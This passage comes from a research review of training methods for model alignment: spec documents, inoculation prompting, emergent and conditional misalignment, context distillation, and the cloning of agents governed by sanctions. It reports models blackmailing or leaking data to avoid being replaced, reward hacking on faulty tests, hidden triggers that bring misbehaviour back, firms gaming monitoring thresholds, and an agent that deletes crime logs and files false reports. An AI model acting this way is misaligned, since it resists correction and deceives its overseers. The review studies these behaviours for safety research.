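Li and colleagues also used tests of "agentic misalignment", in which a model does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In these tests, the model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The demonstrations were short conversations without tools or emails. The table shows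 how often each model took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents were most useful when demonstrations were scarce. With them, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. But Qwen3-32B came close to zero without the documents when it had enough demonstrations with written reasoning, so the documents may improve the final result only slightly for a developer with plenty of data.

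To find out whether the reasons themselves helped, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, divided the rules into detailed sub-rules. Explanations and sub-rules both reduced misalignment, but explanations did more to prevent models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with only the rules, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the explanations, compared with 6%, 2% and 0% for Qwen3.

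### Larger models and weaker effects

Two months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported mostly negative results. The researchers used a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one version on 230,000 documents about AI systems that face a dilemma and act well, and another on as many documents about systems that act badly. A third version skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and related reasoning.

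On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the three versions ranked as expected. The differences mostly disappeared in tests less like the documents. In chat tests, both document-trained versions did at least as well as the third, and usually about as well as each other. On one benchmark about concern for human well-being, the version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. In tests with tools, the average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that reading about alignment may have made it more salient, whichever action the AI in the story chose.

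The two studies are less contradictory than they look. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor demonstrations alone worked nearly as well as the two combined. OpenAI's documents were also stories about dilemmas rather than explanations of a spec.

A team at Google DeepMind later tried the combination on Gemini 3 Flash. The team listed good traits, then generated documents that describe Gemini as having them and conversations that display them. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on all four safety tests, which differed from the training data. The documents improved most of the results and often added to the effect of the conversations. But the team spent weeks without getting any benefit from the documents, and early versions of the model could list the traits without reliably showing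 them in conversation. A model's ability to state a principle is therefore weak evidence that the principle guides its behaviour.

In another early attempt, the team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. The team generated many reasonable examples of this, but the model trained on them also asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". According to the team, data full of "if X, then Y" can teach a model "always Y". This was a fault in Gemini, but an engineer can use the same effect to get the always-penalised policy from a log in which every trip carried the fine.

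### Correct conduct with better and worse reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to reduce similar misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. In tests where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime, it did such things 22% of the time. The researchers first generated thousands of situations like these and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved correctly. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate only to 15%.

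They then generated new transcripts with an extra passage in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The best version described an agent that opposes deception, admits uncertainty and leaves final decisions to humans. They again discarded any transcript with misconduct, and deleted the extra passage before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

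This is a form of context distillation. The student never saw the teacher's hidden instruction, but the transcripts included the teacher's reasons, so the student may not have needed to infer the instruction from conduct. In a published sample, the instructed teacher lists its objections to deception and to falsifying records before it decides what to do. A sample from the uninstructed teacher also ends in correct conduct, but gives much less attention to ethics. Kutasov and colleagues credit the better reasoning in the responses for the result. Testing whether the hidden instruction affects a student in any other way would require removing the explanations and training on the actions alone.

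The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million from situations that resembled the tests, and the resulting model did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. While producing the data, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting may have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons either.

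Training a model on responses without the instructions that shaped them can also do harm. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, studied reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one incorrect test each, so a program could pass every test only by treating the incorrect one as a special case. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it did so 28% of the time. The researchers then deleted the prompt and trained the model on only the honest solutions. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than before. Training on the same solutions with the prompt left in made it cheat less.

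The solutions came with written reasoning, but the filter checked only whether the final program was honest. Half of the reasoning texts mention the tests, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that one is wrong. In one text, the model considers building a special case and then writes the correct program. The student apparently learned to think about passing the tests, and that thinking more often ended in cheating on new problems.

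Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on these solutions. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less, but every model cheated more than it did after training with the prompt left in. This suggests that the reasoning has its own effect, beyond any hidden transfer of traits between a teacher and a student built on the same model. The study used only 146 training examples, and the researchers did not train on the programs without the reasoning, which Azarbal agreed in the online discussion would be a valuable test.

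Anthropic and Azarbal's group used almost the same procedure and got opposite results, even though both had filtered out all misconduct. A similar filter on traces from governed agents would keep one in which the agent behaves well but writes "the camera is on today, so I'll go round". A student that copies this reasoning as well as the route may learn to check for the camera.

### The same insecure code for a harmless purpose

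A cleaner way to hold behaviour fixed is to keep the responses the same and rewrite the requests. Betley and colleagues did this in 2025 in their work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant supplies insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

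As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the user's messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the request gives an innocent explanation for the code, so nothing in the data implies that the assistant means harm.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., April 2026) tested this control again. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions were placed in a message about preparing materials for a class. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero when given the same message, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%. The educational explanation therefore prevented general misalignment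 in both models, but a similar context could still bring it out in GPT-4.1.

### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the idea behind the educational control into a general method. The engineer trains the model on the same responses but adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction when she uses the model. In one experiment, every training response was in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

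The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" similarly prevented most of the emergent misalignment from insecure code. Training on a dataset in which the assistant only states unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, had also made the model somewhat misaligned, and the prompt worked there too. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model picks up malign intent even in harmless data, and that the prompt "explains away" this intent, just as a running sprinkler makes a wet pavement weaker evidence of rain.

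*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this as a subtraction. Write π₀(y | C) for the original model's probability of giving response *y* in context *C*, and q(y) for the response's probability in the training data. *C₀* is a neutral context and *Cₛ* is the same context with the inoculation prompt. Then

log[q(y) / π₀(y | Cₛ)] = log[q(y) / π₀(y | C₀)] − log[π₀(y | Cₛ) / π₀(y | C₀)]

The left side measures how far training still has to move the model when the prompt is present. The last term measures how much of the distance the prompt has already covered. Suppose every answer in the data is in Spanish, and the probability of a Spanish answer is 0.1% without the prompt and 98% with it. The prompt reduces the distance from 6.9 to 0.02, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to become more inclined to speak Spanish.

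The subtraction also explains why the opposite kind of mismatch can help. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on very well-behaved responses that followed an instruction to stop at nothing. Because the instruction makes good behaviour less likely, training has to change the model more, and misalignment fell further than it did without the instruction.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a similar theory and add a number *k* for how fully the effects of training carry over between contexts with and without the prompt, where 1 means completely. Their theory suggests choosing a prompt that already elicits the bad trait strongly and the good trait weakly, which an engineer can measure before training. A member of the project later wrote, in the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, that the team had originally expected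 the prompt to work by turning bad behaviour into obedience, but that they now thought it works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not have to strengthen a bad character.

### Where the suppressed behaviour comes back

Training that leaves a model's general tendencies unchanged can still teach it to behave badly in particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other recipes were safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the set, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when the researchers added references to the sea to the same questions.

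| Standard question | Misaligned | Sea-themed version | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | The same, for a seafood dinner | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a road trip | 0% | Being bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

Fish is a cue like the banner in the yard, but the banner affects only the clone's choice of route, while fish also triggered bad behaviour unrelated to recipes.

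Dubiński and colleagues found a similar result when they diluted insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, reduced the rate with the Python prompt to 0.41%. A developer who didn't know about the insecure code would have had little reason to test with that prompt.

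Inoculated models behave the same way. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, GPT-4.1 became misaligned under several harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not make the original model or one trained on secure code misaligned.

A model trained on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used the distinctive format of the 90 examples. Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this by training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In most training runs, the model then almost never gave the name without a system prompt, but it did so nearly every time when they put the inoculation prompt back. It also often gave the name with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt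 any unexpected characters". The rates varied greatly between runs, and with a differently worded inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts brought the name back.

Inoculation, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, became safer with two changes to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. When they reused that prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the wrong answers used in training, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a related experiment, the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 18.4% after training on answers from a teacher that did not reason first, and 3.1% when the data included a teacher's reasoning. That reasoning often contains an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, such as that the user wants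 one. The explanation can account for only part of the drop, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers kept the reasoning teacher's answers but removed its reasoning.

### A belief that did not prevent the damage

An inoculation prompt has to be present during the training that might do harm. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, September 2026) tested whether documents could protect a model beforehand. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a legitimate way to help developers find weaknesses. They then taught the model to cheat through reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests. The model learned by trial and error rather than by copying, but the experiment addresses the same question because it changed only the meaning of the cheating, not the behaviour.

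The documents led the model to defend reward hacking when asked directly and in debates, and to judge its own cheating more favourably. Yet it became more misaligned after learning to cheat than a model that had never seen the documents. On a combined score where higher is worse, the four runs with documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them between 0.25 and 0.36. An inoculation prompt during reinforcement learning kept the score about as low as in models that never learned to cheat.

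Jose and Stastny propose that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. General training data presumably already links cheating with bad character, whereas nothing linked the cheese preferences with affordability before Li and colleagues wrote their documents. To test this, Jose and Stastny wrote other documents that describe reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat. They acknowledge that the distinction between old and new associations is loose, because the documents that failed also tried to create a new link, between cheating and helpfulness. They tested one model, and a much larger set of the documents that failed might have worked.

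The result is a warning for an engineer who plans to explain a rule to a model and then train it on governed traces. If she asks the model why robots avoid the yard, it could give the answer she wanted, but she still would not know how the traces will affect its behaviour elsewhere.

### Does the student infer a motive?

Researchers interpret these results in two ways. A student might infer the motive or character that best explains the demonstrated behaviour, then act on it in new situations. Or it might only associate the behaviour with whatever accompanied it, such as a phrase, a format or another trait.

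The educational control favours the first interpretation, because the code is identical and the user's purpose determines whether misalignment spreads. The failure of placebo prompts also favours it. Tan and colleagues tried a prompt that closely resembled a successful one but did not mention errors in the code, and it gave no protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* confirms that prompts requesting the bad trait work better than placebos. It also reports that some protection remains when the prompt is present at test time. If the prompt only marked the context in which to misbehave, restoring it should remove all the protection.

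But part of the benefit comes from the prompt marking a context. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) finds that even an arbitrary prompt can keep a trait from spreading if it is the same in every training example, because the model learns to show the trait only when the prompt is present. Varying the wording of an inoculation prompt weakens this effect, which helps the wanted trait spread but also brings back some of the unwanted one. Comparing a model with and without its training prompt therefore overstates how much the prompt's meaning matters.

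The prompts that reactivate bad behaviour are also hard to reconcile with an inferred motive. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought out the Hitler persona, although a model that had learned "misbehave when someone asks for it" should not respond to a prompt that forbids the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same problem with an invented word that marks a context for bad behaviour. Prompts that negate the word often still elicit the behaviour, though the strength of the effect varies widely between training runs.

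Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for what the effective prompts have in common. They trained Qwen models on bad advice with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The 7B model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. For many other prompts, they compared the model's internal activity just before it began to answer with its average activity on the training examples. The similarity predicted which prompts would bring back the misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. Similarity between the texts of the prompts was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.67.

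So the association seems to be with an internal state rather than with particular words. That state could represent something like a malicious character, which would make the two interpretations more similar. But the study shows only a correlation, because Kwon and colleagues did not change the internal state to see whether the behaviour changed as a result.

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) shows that association alone, without any motive, can bring out a second trait when a model is trained on the first. The researchers wrote documents about invented characters with two unrelated traits, such as one who loves owls and acacia trees. After training on the documents, a model showed neither preference, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to prefer owls, it also began to name the acacia as its favourite tree. Across three characters and two models, the second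 trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, and it never appeared without training on the documents. Fine-tuning on a similar trait that was not in the documents, such as a love of eagles, brought out the second trait in at most 10% of answers.

Models can also chain these links. One set of documents describes a character who explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Another set describes someone who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. A model trained on both sets, then fine-tuned only on the duck style, recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned ducks and whisky together.

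Loving owls is no reason to love acacias, so the student cannot have inferred the second preference from a motive behind the first. It may have inferred that it was playing a particular character, or simply learned that the traits go together. A learned association could also explain the cheese experiment, because its documents repeatedly connect cheese with affordability or with America. The experiment shows that documents can determine how a behaviour generalises, but not that the model treats the value as its reason for preferring cream cheese.

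For a governed agent, the two interpretations lead to different predictions. Suppose an engineer trains an agent on transcripts from the yard in which the banner about camera logs is visible, then replaces the banner with a notice that no camera logs are kept. If the agent has inferred a wish to avoid fines, it should now take the shortcut. If it associates detours with the words "camera logs", it might still take the detour, and it might take the shortcut at another site where a sign announces the same monitoring in different words.

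## Agents under sanctions: how they behave and what a student takes from them

The yard and its fines are invented, but researchers have begun to place language-model agents under working systems of monitoring and sanctions, mostly in simulations. These experiments produce records of behavior under sanctions that an engineer might want to train a student model to imitate.

### Firms that face fines for dividing a market

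In the experiment that *Institutional AI* reported in January 2026, two language models run rival firms that sell the same two products. Each round, the firms decide how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total supply rises, a setup economists call Cournot competition. One firm makes the first product more cheaply and the other the second, so both can earn more by dividing the market, each leaving one product to its rival. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that language models come to divide markets this way even when they aren't told to collude and can't communicate.

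The experiment compared three regimes over 90 runs each, using six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

- Ungoverned firms try to maximise long-run profit, and no rule restrains them.
- Firms under a written prohibition have the same goal, but their prompt forbids collusion and market division and warns that someone may be monitoring them. Nothing happens if they disobey.
- Firms under sanctions face a program that checks the public sales figures for signs of collusion. It issues a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. A firm that goes back to competing can regain good standing.

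A collusion tier from 0 to 4 measures how much the firms specialised, and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with ordinary competition.

| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it (3.6 against 2.9).

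The firms under sanctions also had more information than the others. Every round, they received a notice with their status (clear, under review, penalised or rehabilitated), their rival's status, penalties paid so far, and advice on how to recover, such as making more of both products. None of the three regimes sent these notices without also imposing fines, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the fines and how much from the repeated advice. The tier also relies on the same two signs of collusion that the program polices, specialisation and dominance, so firms that learned to comply with the program would score well even if they kept prices high in some other way. Total profit was 16% lower than for the ungoverned firms, but fines account for part of that difference.

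### The deterrence condition in numbers

*Institutional AI* gives a condition under which sanctions should deter a firm that cares only about profit:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding.

In the market that Lin and colleagues studied, the price of each product is 100 minus half the total supply, and a unit costs 40 or 50 to make, depending on the firm. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns 1,444 per round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and earns 1,800, so Δπ is 356. A fine of 35% of the round's profit comes to 630 and deters collusion if *p* is at least 56%. The minimum *p* falls to 26% with a 75% fine and 20% with a 100% fine.

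These thresholds assume that a firm risks a fine in every round in which it colludes. But detection takes time, and the extra profit accumulates. Five rounds of collusion bring in an extra 1,778, nearly as much as the firm would lose to one fine at the highest rate. In the experiment, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average, and the first step on the ladder was a warning that carried no fine. The condition therefore needs either a probability per round or a Δπ that covers all the rounds before a sanction.

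Profit is the only motive in the condition. *Institutional AI* states that purely self-interested firms can comply even if they would collude without enforcement. The companion paper on the theory, also titled *Institutional AI*, argues that because developers can't rely on an agent's internal values, institutions should be designed to make compliance the best choice whatever the agent's dispositions. This helps a regulator, who doesn't need to know why a firm complies, but an engineer who wants to clone the firm does need to know, because firms deterred from colluding and firms that don't want to collude can produce the same record of behavior.

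### What a clone of the governed firms would learn

For future work, *Institutional AI* proposes collecting traces from governed agents and either cloning the compliant ones or training a model to maximise profit after penalties. The companion paper calls the general approach "reinforcement learning through institutional feedback" and argues that behaviour under a well-designed institution contains information about good conduct that neither human raters nor written principles can fully specify. Neither paper carries out the training.

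The averaging result for behavioural cloning lets us make a rough prediction. Suppose we reduce each run to a single choice, and firms divide the market in 24.4% of governed runs and 71.1% of ungoverned runs. These are the rates of strong or severe collusion in the experiment. An ideal clone would then divide the market at the following rates.

| Training runs | Notices in the training data | Rate when the clone receives notices | Rate when it receives none |
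|---|---|---|---|
| Governed only | Kept | 24% | Not determined by the data |
| Governed only | Removed | Not determined by the data | 24% |
| Half governed, half ungoverned | Kept | 24% | 71% |
| Half governed, half ungoverned | Removed | Not determined by the data | 48% |

When every training run contains notices, the data don't determine what the clone does without them, and its behaviour there will probably depend on the model it started from. The models that ran the firms already divide the market in most ungoverned runs. If the engineer starts from one of them, fine-tuning on examples that all contain a notice may change its behaviour only where a notice appears, much as the models with conditional misalignment misbehaved only in contexts that resembled their training data.

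A regulator might also keep sending notices but stop enforcing the rule, so every notice would list the firm's status as "clear". In the training data, firms start out clear and receive their first sanction around the fifth round, so the "clear" rounds include those in which many firms were moving towards dividing the market. A clone that has learned to respond to its status would tend to behave as the demonstrators did before their first sanction.

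Removing the notices from governed runs brings the clone closest to the always-penalised policy, although here that policy still divides the market in a quarter of runs. The engineer would also have to remove references to fines from the plans and insights that the firms write after each round and read again in later ones. A note such as "make more of product B to avoid another fine" would keep the penalty in the clone's input, and the clone would also learn to write such notes. It might then base its decisions on fines that nobody had imposed.

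When only some runs had notices, keeping the notices in the training data teaches conditional compliance directly. Removing them produces the average of 48% and can also cause self-delusion. Of the 86 runs with strong or severe collusion in the mixed data, 64 were ungoverned, so a clone that sees itself dividing the market would raise its estimate of the probability that it is ungoverned from 50% to 74%.

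### Keeping only the compliant traces

The proposal is to clone compliant traces, and the result depends on what counts as compliant. If a single sanction disqualifies a run, only 9 of the 90 governed runs remain. If the engineer instead keeps every run without strong or severe collusion, she has 68. Her clone would then almost always compete when it receives notices, but she still wouldn't know how it behaves without them.

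The same filter is more useful on the mixed data, where it leaves the 68 governed runs and 26 ungoverned ones. Firms avoid strong collusion in both groups, so the clone no longer has a basis in the data for linking its conduct to the notices. This makes the 26 ungoverned runs especially valuable, but an engineer who collected only governed traces wouldn't have them. Some of the firms in these runs may just have failed to discover that dividing the market is profitable, so their restraint doesn't prove good intentions.

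Filtering out whole runs also discards the rounds in which a firm colluded, received a sanction and then went back to competing. A clone that drifted into collusion would have few examples of how to stop. The engineer could keep those recoveries and delete only the rounds of collusion, but most of them would be responses to a notice, so a clone might not recover without one.

The program that monitors the firms is also an imperfect filter. Its designers set the thresholds to avoid false accusations and accepted that it would miss some collusion in early rounds. The missed collusion would stay in the filtered traces.

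Malicious agents can also corrupt the filter. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned agents filed false reports against rule-abiding competitors. In two of their three simulated environments, a simple reporting scheme removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. An engineer who treated removal as a sign of bad conduct would discard many of the good agents' traces she wanted to keep.

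### Training on profit after penalties

The other proposal uses the institution as a source of reward, so the student no longer has to reproduce what the demonstrators did. Suppose a firm that divides the market has a 50% chance per round of a 1,350 fine. The expected penalty of 675 exceeds the extra profit of 356. A student that maximises profit after penalties will compete when it reads a notice that fines apply, and divide the market when it knows that they don't. This is the responsive policy, and training on this reward would teach it more sharply than cloning would.

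If the student can't tell which runs are governed, it has to choose one policy for all of them. With half of the runs governed, the expected penalty falls to 338 and dividing the market is always more profitable. With 60% governed, the expected penalty is 405 and competing is always more profitable. A clone would divide the market at a rate between the demonstrators' two rates, but this student switches from always dividing it to always competing when 53% of runs are governed. Baum and colleagues' objection applies fully here, because the student learns the rule only as a penalty to weigh against profit.

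Training on net profit also rewards a student for staying just inside the thresholds. A penalised firm can obtain relief only once a concentration index is at or below 0.65. The index is the sum of the squared market shares for a product. In Lin and colleagues' market, it is 0.54 under competition and 1 when one firm sells everything. A firm could hold 77% of the sales of its cheaper product and still qualify. Two firms that settled on such a split could earn about 1,667 each per round, which is 63% of the gain from complete collusion. The program's other checks might catch them, and *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. A clone has no incentive to search for loopholes, though it would copy any that the demonstrators had found.

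### An agent that took 54 of 57 sanctions and carried on

Both proposals assume that sanctions influence the demonstrators. In November 2026, *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin) described a simulated town where sanctions had little visible influence on the main offender. Ten agents work, talk, vote and make laws there, and they can also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. All ten use the same Grok model but have different written profiles. The profile for one agent, Anchor, includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict".

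In one study, any victim or witness could report a crime from anywhere in the town, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction. The study compared two kinds of proof over five runs each. Reports backed by witnesses succeeded about as often as similar cases do in New South Wales, while a signed record of every action proved any genuine report. There were 154 crimes with witness proof and 118 with the signed record.

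Anchor committed 233 of these 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The sanctioned agent offended again after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight came just before the run ended. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Hyland-Wood and colleagues write that Anchor, in its reasoning, treated a report as more conflict and not as a penalty.

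The sanctions were also too weak to meet the deterrence condition. By the researchers' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 from a proven report, and agents reported about a third of crimes. The expected loss was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. Even with certain proof, agents would have had to report 38% of crimes before the expected loss outweighed the gain. The study therefore doesn't show that Anchor would have ignored a sanction large enough to outweigh the gain from crime, though Anchor's stated reasoning makes this plausible.

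The other nine agents don't fit the condition either, because they committed few crimes even though crime was profitable. They committed 28 crimes with witness proof and 11 with the signed record. They received only three sanctions between them, so experience of punishment can't explain much of this difference. The prompt may explain it, since agents in the signed-record group read that a reported crime is always proven. The difference could also be due to chance, because each group had five runs and results varied widely between runs. Some agents seem to respond to threatened penalties. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an earlier simulation, *Law in Silico*, in which more severe punishments lowered crime rates when agents made single decisions.

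### What a clone of Anchor would learn

When fines deter a firm, its traces understate how willing it is to break the rule. Anchor's traces show its willingness fairly clearly, because it offends whether or not it has just been fined. An engineer who cloned Anchor and then abolished the sanctions should expect little change in behaviour. The label "governed trace" would mislead her only if she assumed that governance had shaped the behaviour in the record.

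A pooled record of all ten agents is more dangerous, especially if it omits their profiles. The profile is then the hidden cause of the crimes, and a clone can mistake sanctions for that cause. Assuming all ten agents lived through every run, Anchor committed about 0.49 crimes per hour and the other agents averaged about 0.01. An agent that has just been sanctioned has a 95% chance of being Anchor. A clone given the sanction but not the profile should therefore predict about 0.46 crimes in the next hour, eight times the town average. It would learn to commit crimes after being sanctioned, even if no agent in the record ever offended because of a sanction.

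The market could produce a similar correlation, because most penalised firms are ones that divide the market. One published notice, from round 25 of a run, went to a GPT-5 Mini firm that had already paid $3,028 in penalties, faced a penalty rate of 100% and had not complied in any recent round. A clone trained on many traces like this might treat "penalised" as a sign that the firm colludes.

The problem also remains in the record when violations are impossible. In eight other runs, software blocked every attempted crime. The agents made 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. Anchor appears to obey the law if the engineer records only completed actions, but if she records the attempts too, the clone learns to keep making them. This matters once the clone works somewhere that doesn't block every crime.

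Whoever keeps the record can distort it further. In a later study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues split the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform and cheated. It let its own agent, Anchor, commit 71 crimes, deleted them from the log, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. An engineer who selected compliant agents from this log would keep Anchor's traces and discard those of the innocent agents. When every organisation checked the record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions.

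### When mentioning a small fine reduces compliance

In August 2026, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how the wording and enforcement of a rule affect a purchasing agent in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* They had twelve models recommend a supplier of toner cartridges under a new environmental regulation. The cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without it charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. They varied whether the prompt commanded the agent to use certified suppliers or just stated that a regulation existed, and what it said about fines. They ran each combination 25 times, so the rate for a single combination is approximate.

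| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small and unlikely fine | Statement of fact, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |

The percentages are how often each model chose a certified supplier. Gemini returned to 100% when the prompt combined the command with a large fine that was likely to be imposed. With the factual wording, a small fine lowered compliance in half of the twelve models, and Grok's compliance fell from 60% to 8%.

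Gemini's response is consistent with the deterrence condition if Δπ is the $2,400 the company saves by breaking the rule. The small fine is also $2,400, so complying pays only if an audit is certain, and the prompt describes an audit as unlikely. The large fine is $7,200, so complying pays once the probability of an audit reaches one third, and the prompt describes an audit as likely. Qwen and GPT-OSS followed the command even when breaking it would have paid.

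Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop in compliance to the rise in lateness at the Israeli day-care centres, and conclude that stating a penalty turns a prohibition into a calculation of costs and benefits. But whenever they told agents the fine was small, they also said an audit was unlikely. An agent that had been weighing costs all along, and had assumed a heavier penalty, would also comply less after learning this. Gneezy and Rustichini faced the same ambiguity with the parents. Testing a small but certain fine would help separate the two explanations.

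Governed traces revealed a difference in the demonstrators' reasons only when enforcement was weak. Under the command without a fine, GPT-OSS and Gemini both chose certified suppliers every time, so a clone trained only on their choices would learn the same policy from either. An engineer who wants demonstrators that don't depend on deterrence should therefore record some runs in which breaking the rule would be profitable.

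Other parts of the prompt can be hidden incentives too. Under weak enforcement, telling the model that a peer company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. A request that stressed an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less with the factual wording and a small fine. A log that omitted these details would show opposite choices under the same rule and fine.

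The agents usually gave their reasons. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the response mentioned the regulation before recommending an uncertified supplier. Okamoto and colleagues didn't classify the reasons in compliant responses, and an engineer would need to know those reasons before cloning the agents. A student may learn something different from "the law requires a certificate" than from "a fine would cost more than we save", even if both lead to the same purchase.

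### Dispositions that pass through ordinary answers

Neither *Institutional AI* nor Okamoto, Hyland-Wood, Ye and their colleagues trained a student on governed traces and then removed the sanctions. The closest available evidence comes from distillation experiments on what else a student learns from a teacher whose outputs look harmless.

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model can pass on a preference, or even misalignment, through seemingly unrelated data. In their experiments on "subliminal learning", a teacher model with some trait writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on the numbers acquires the trait. Filtering the data doesn't prevent this, but the transfer is reliable mainly when the two share a base model.

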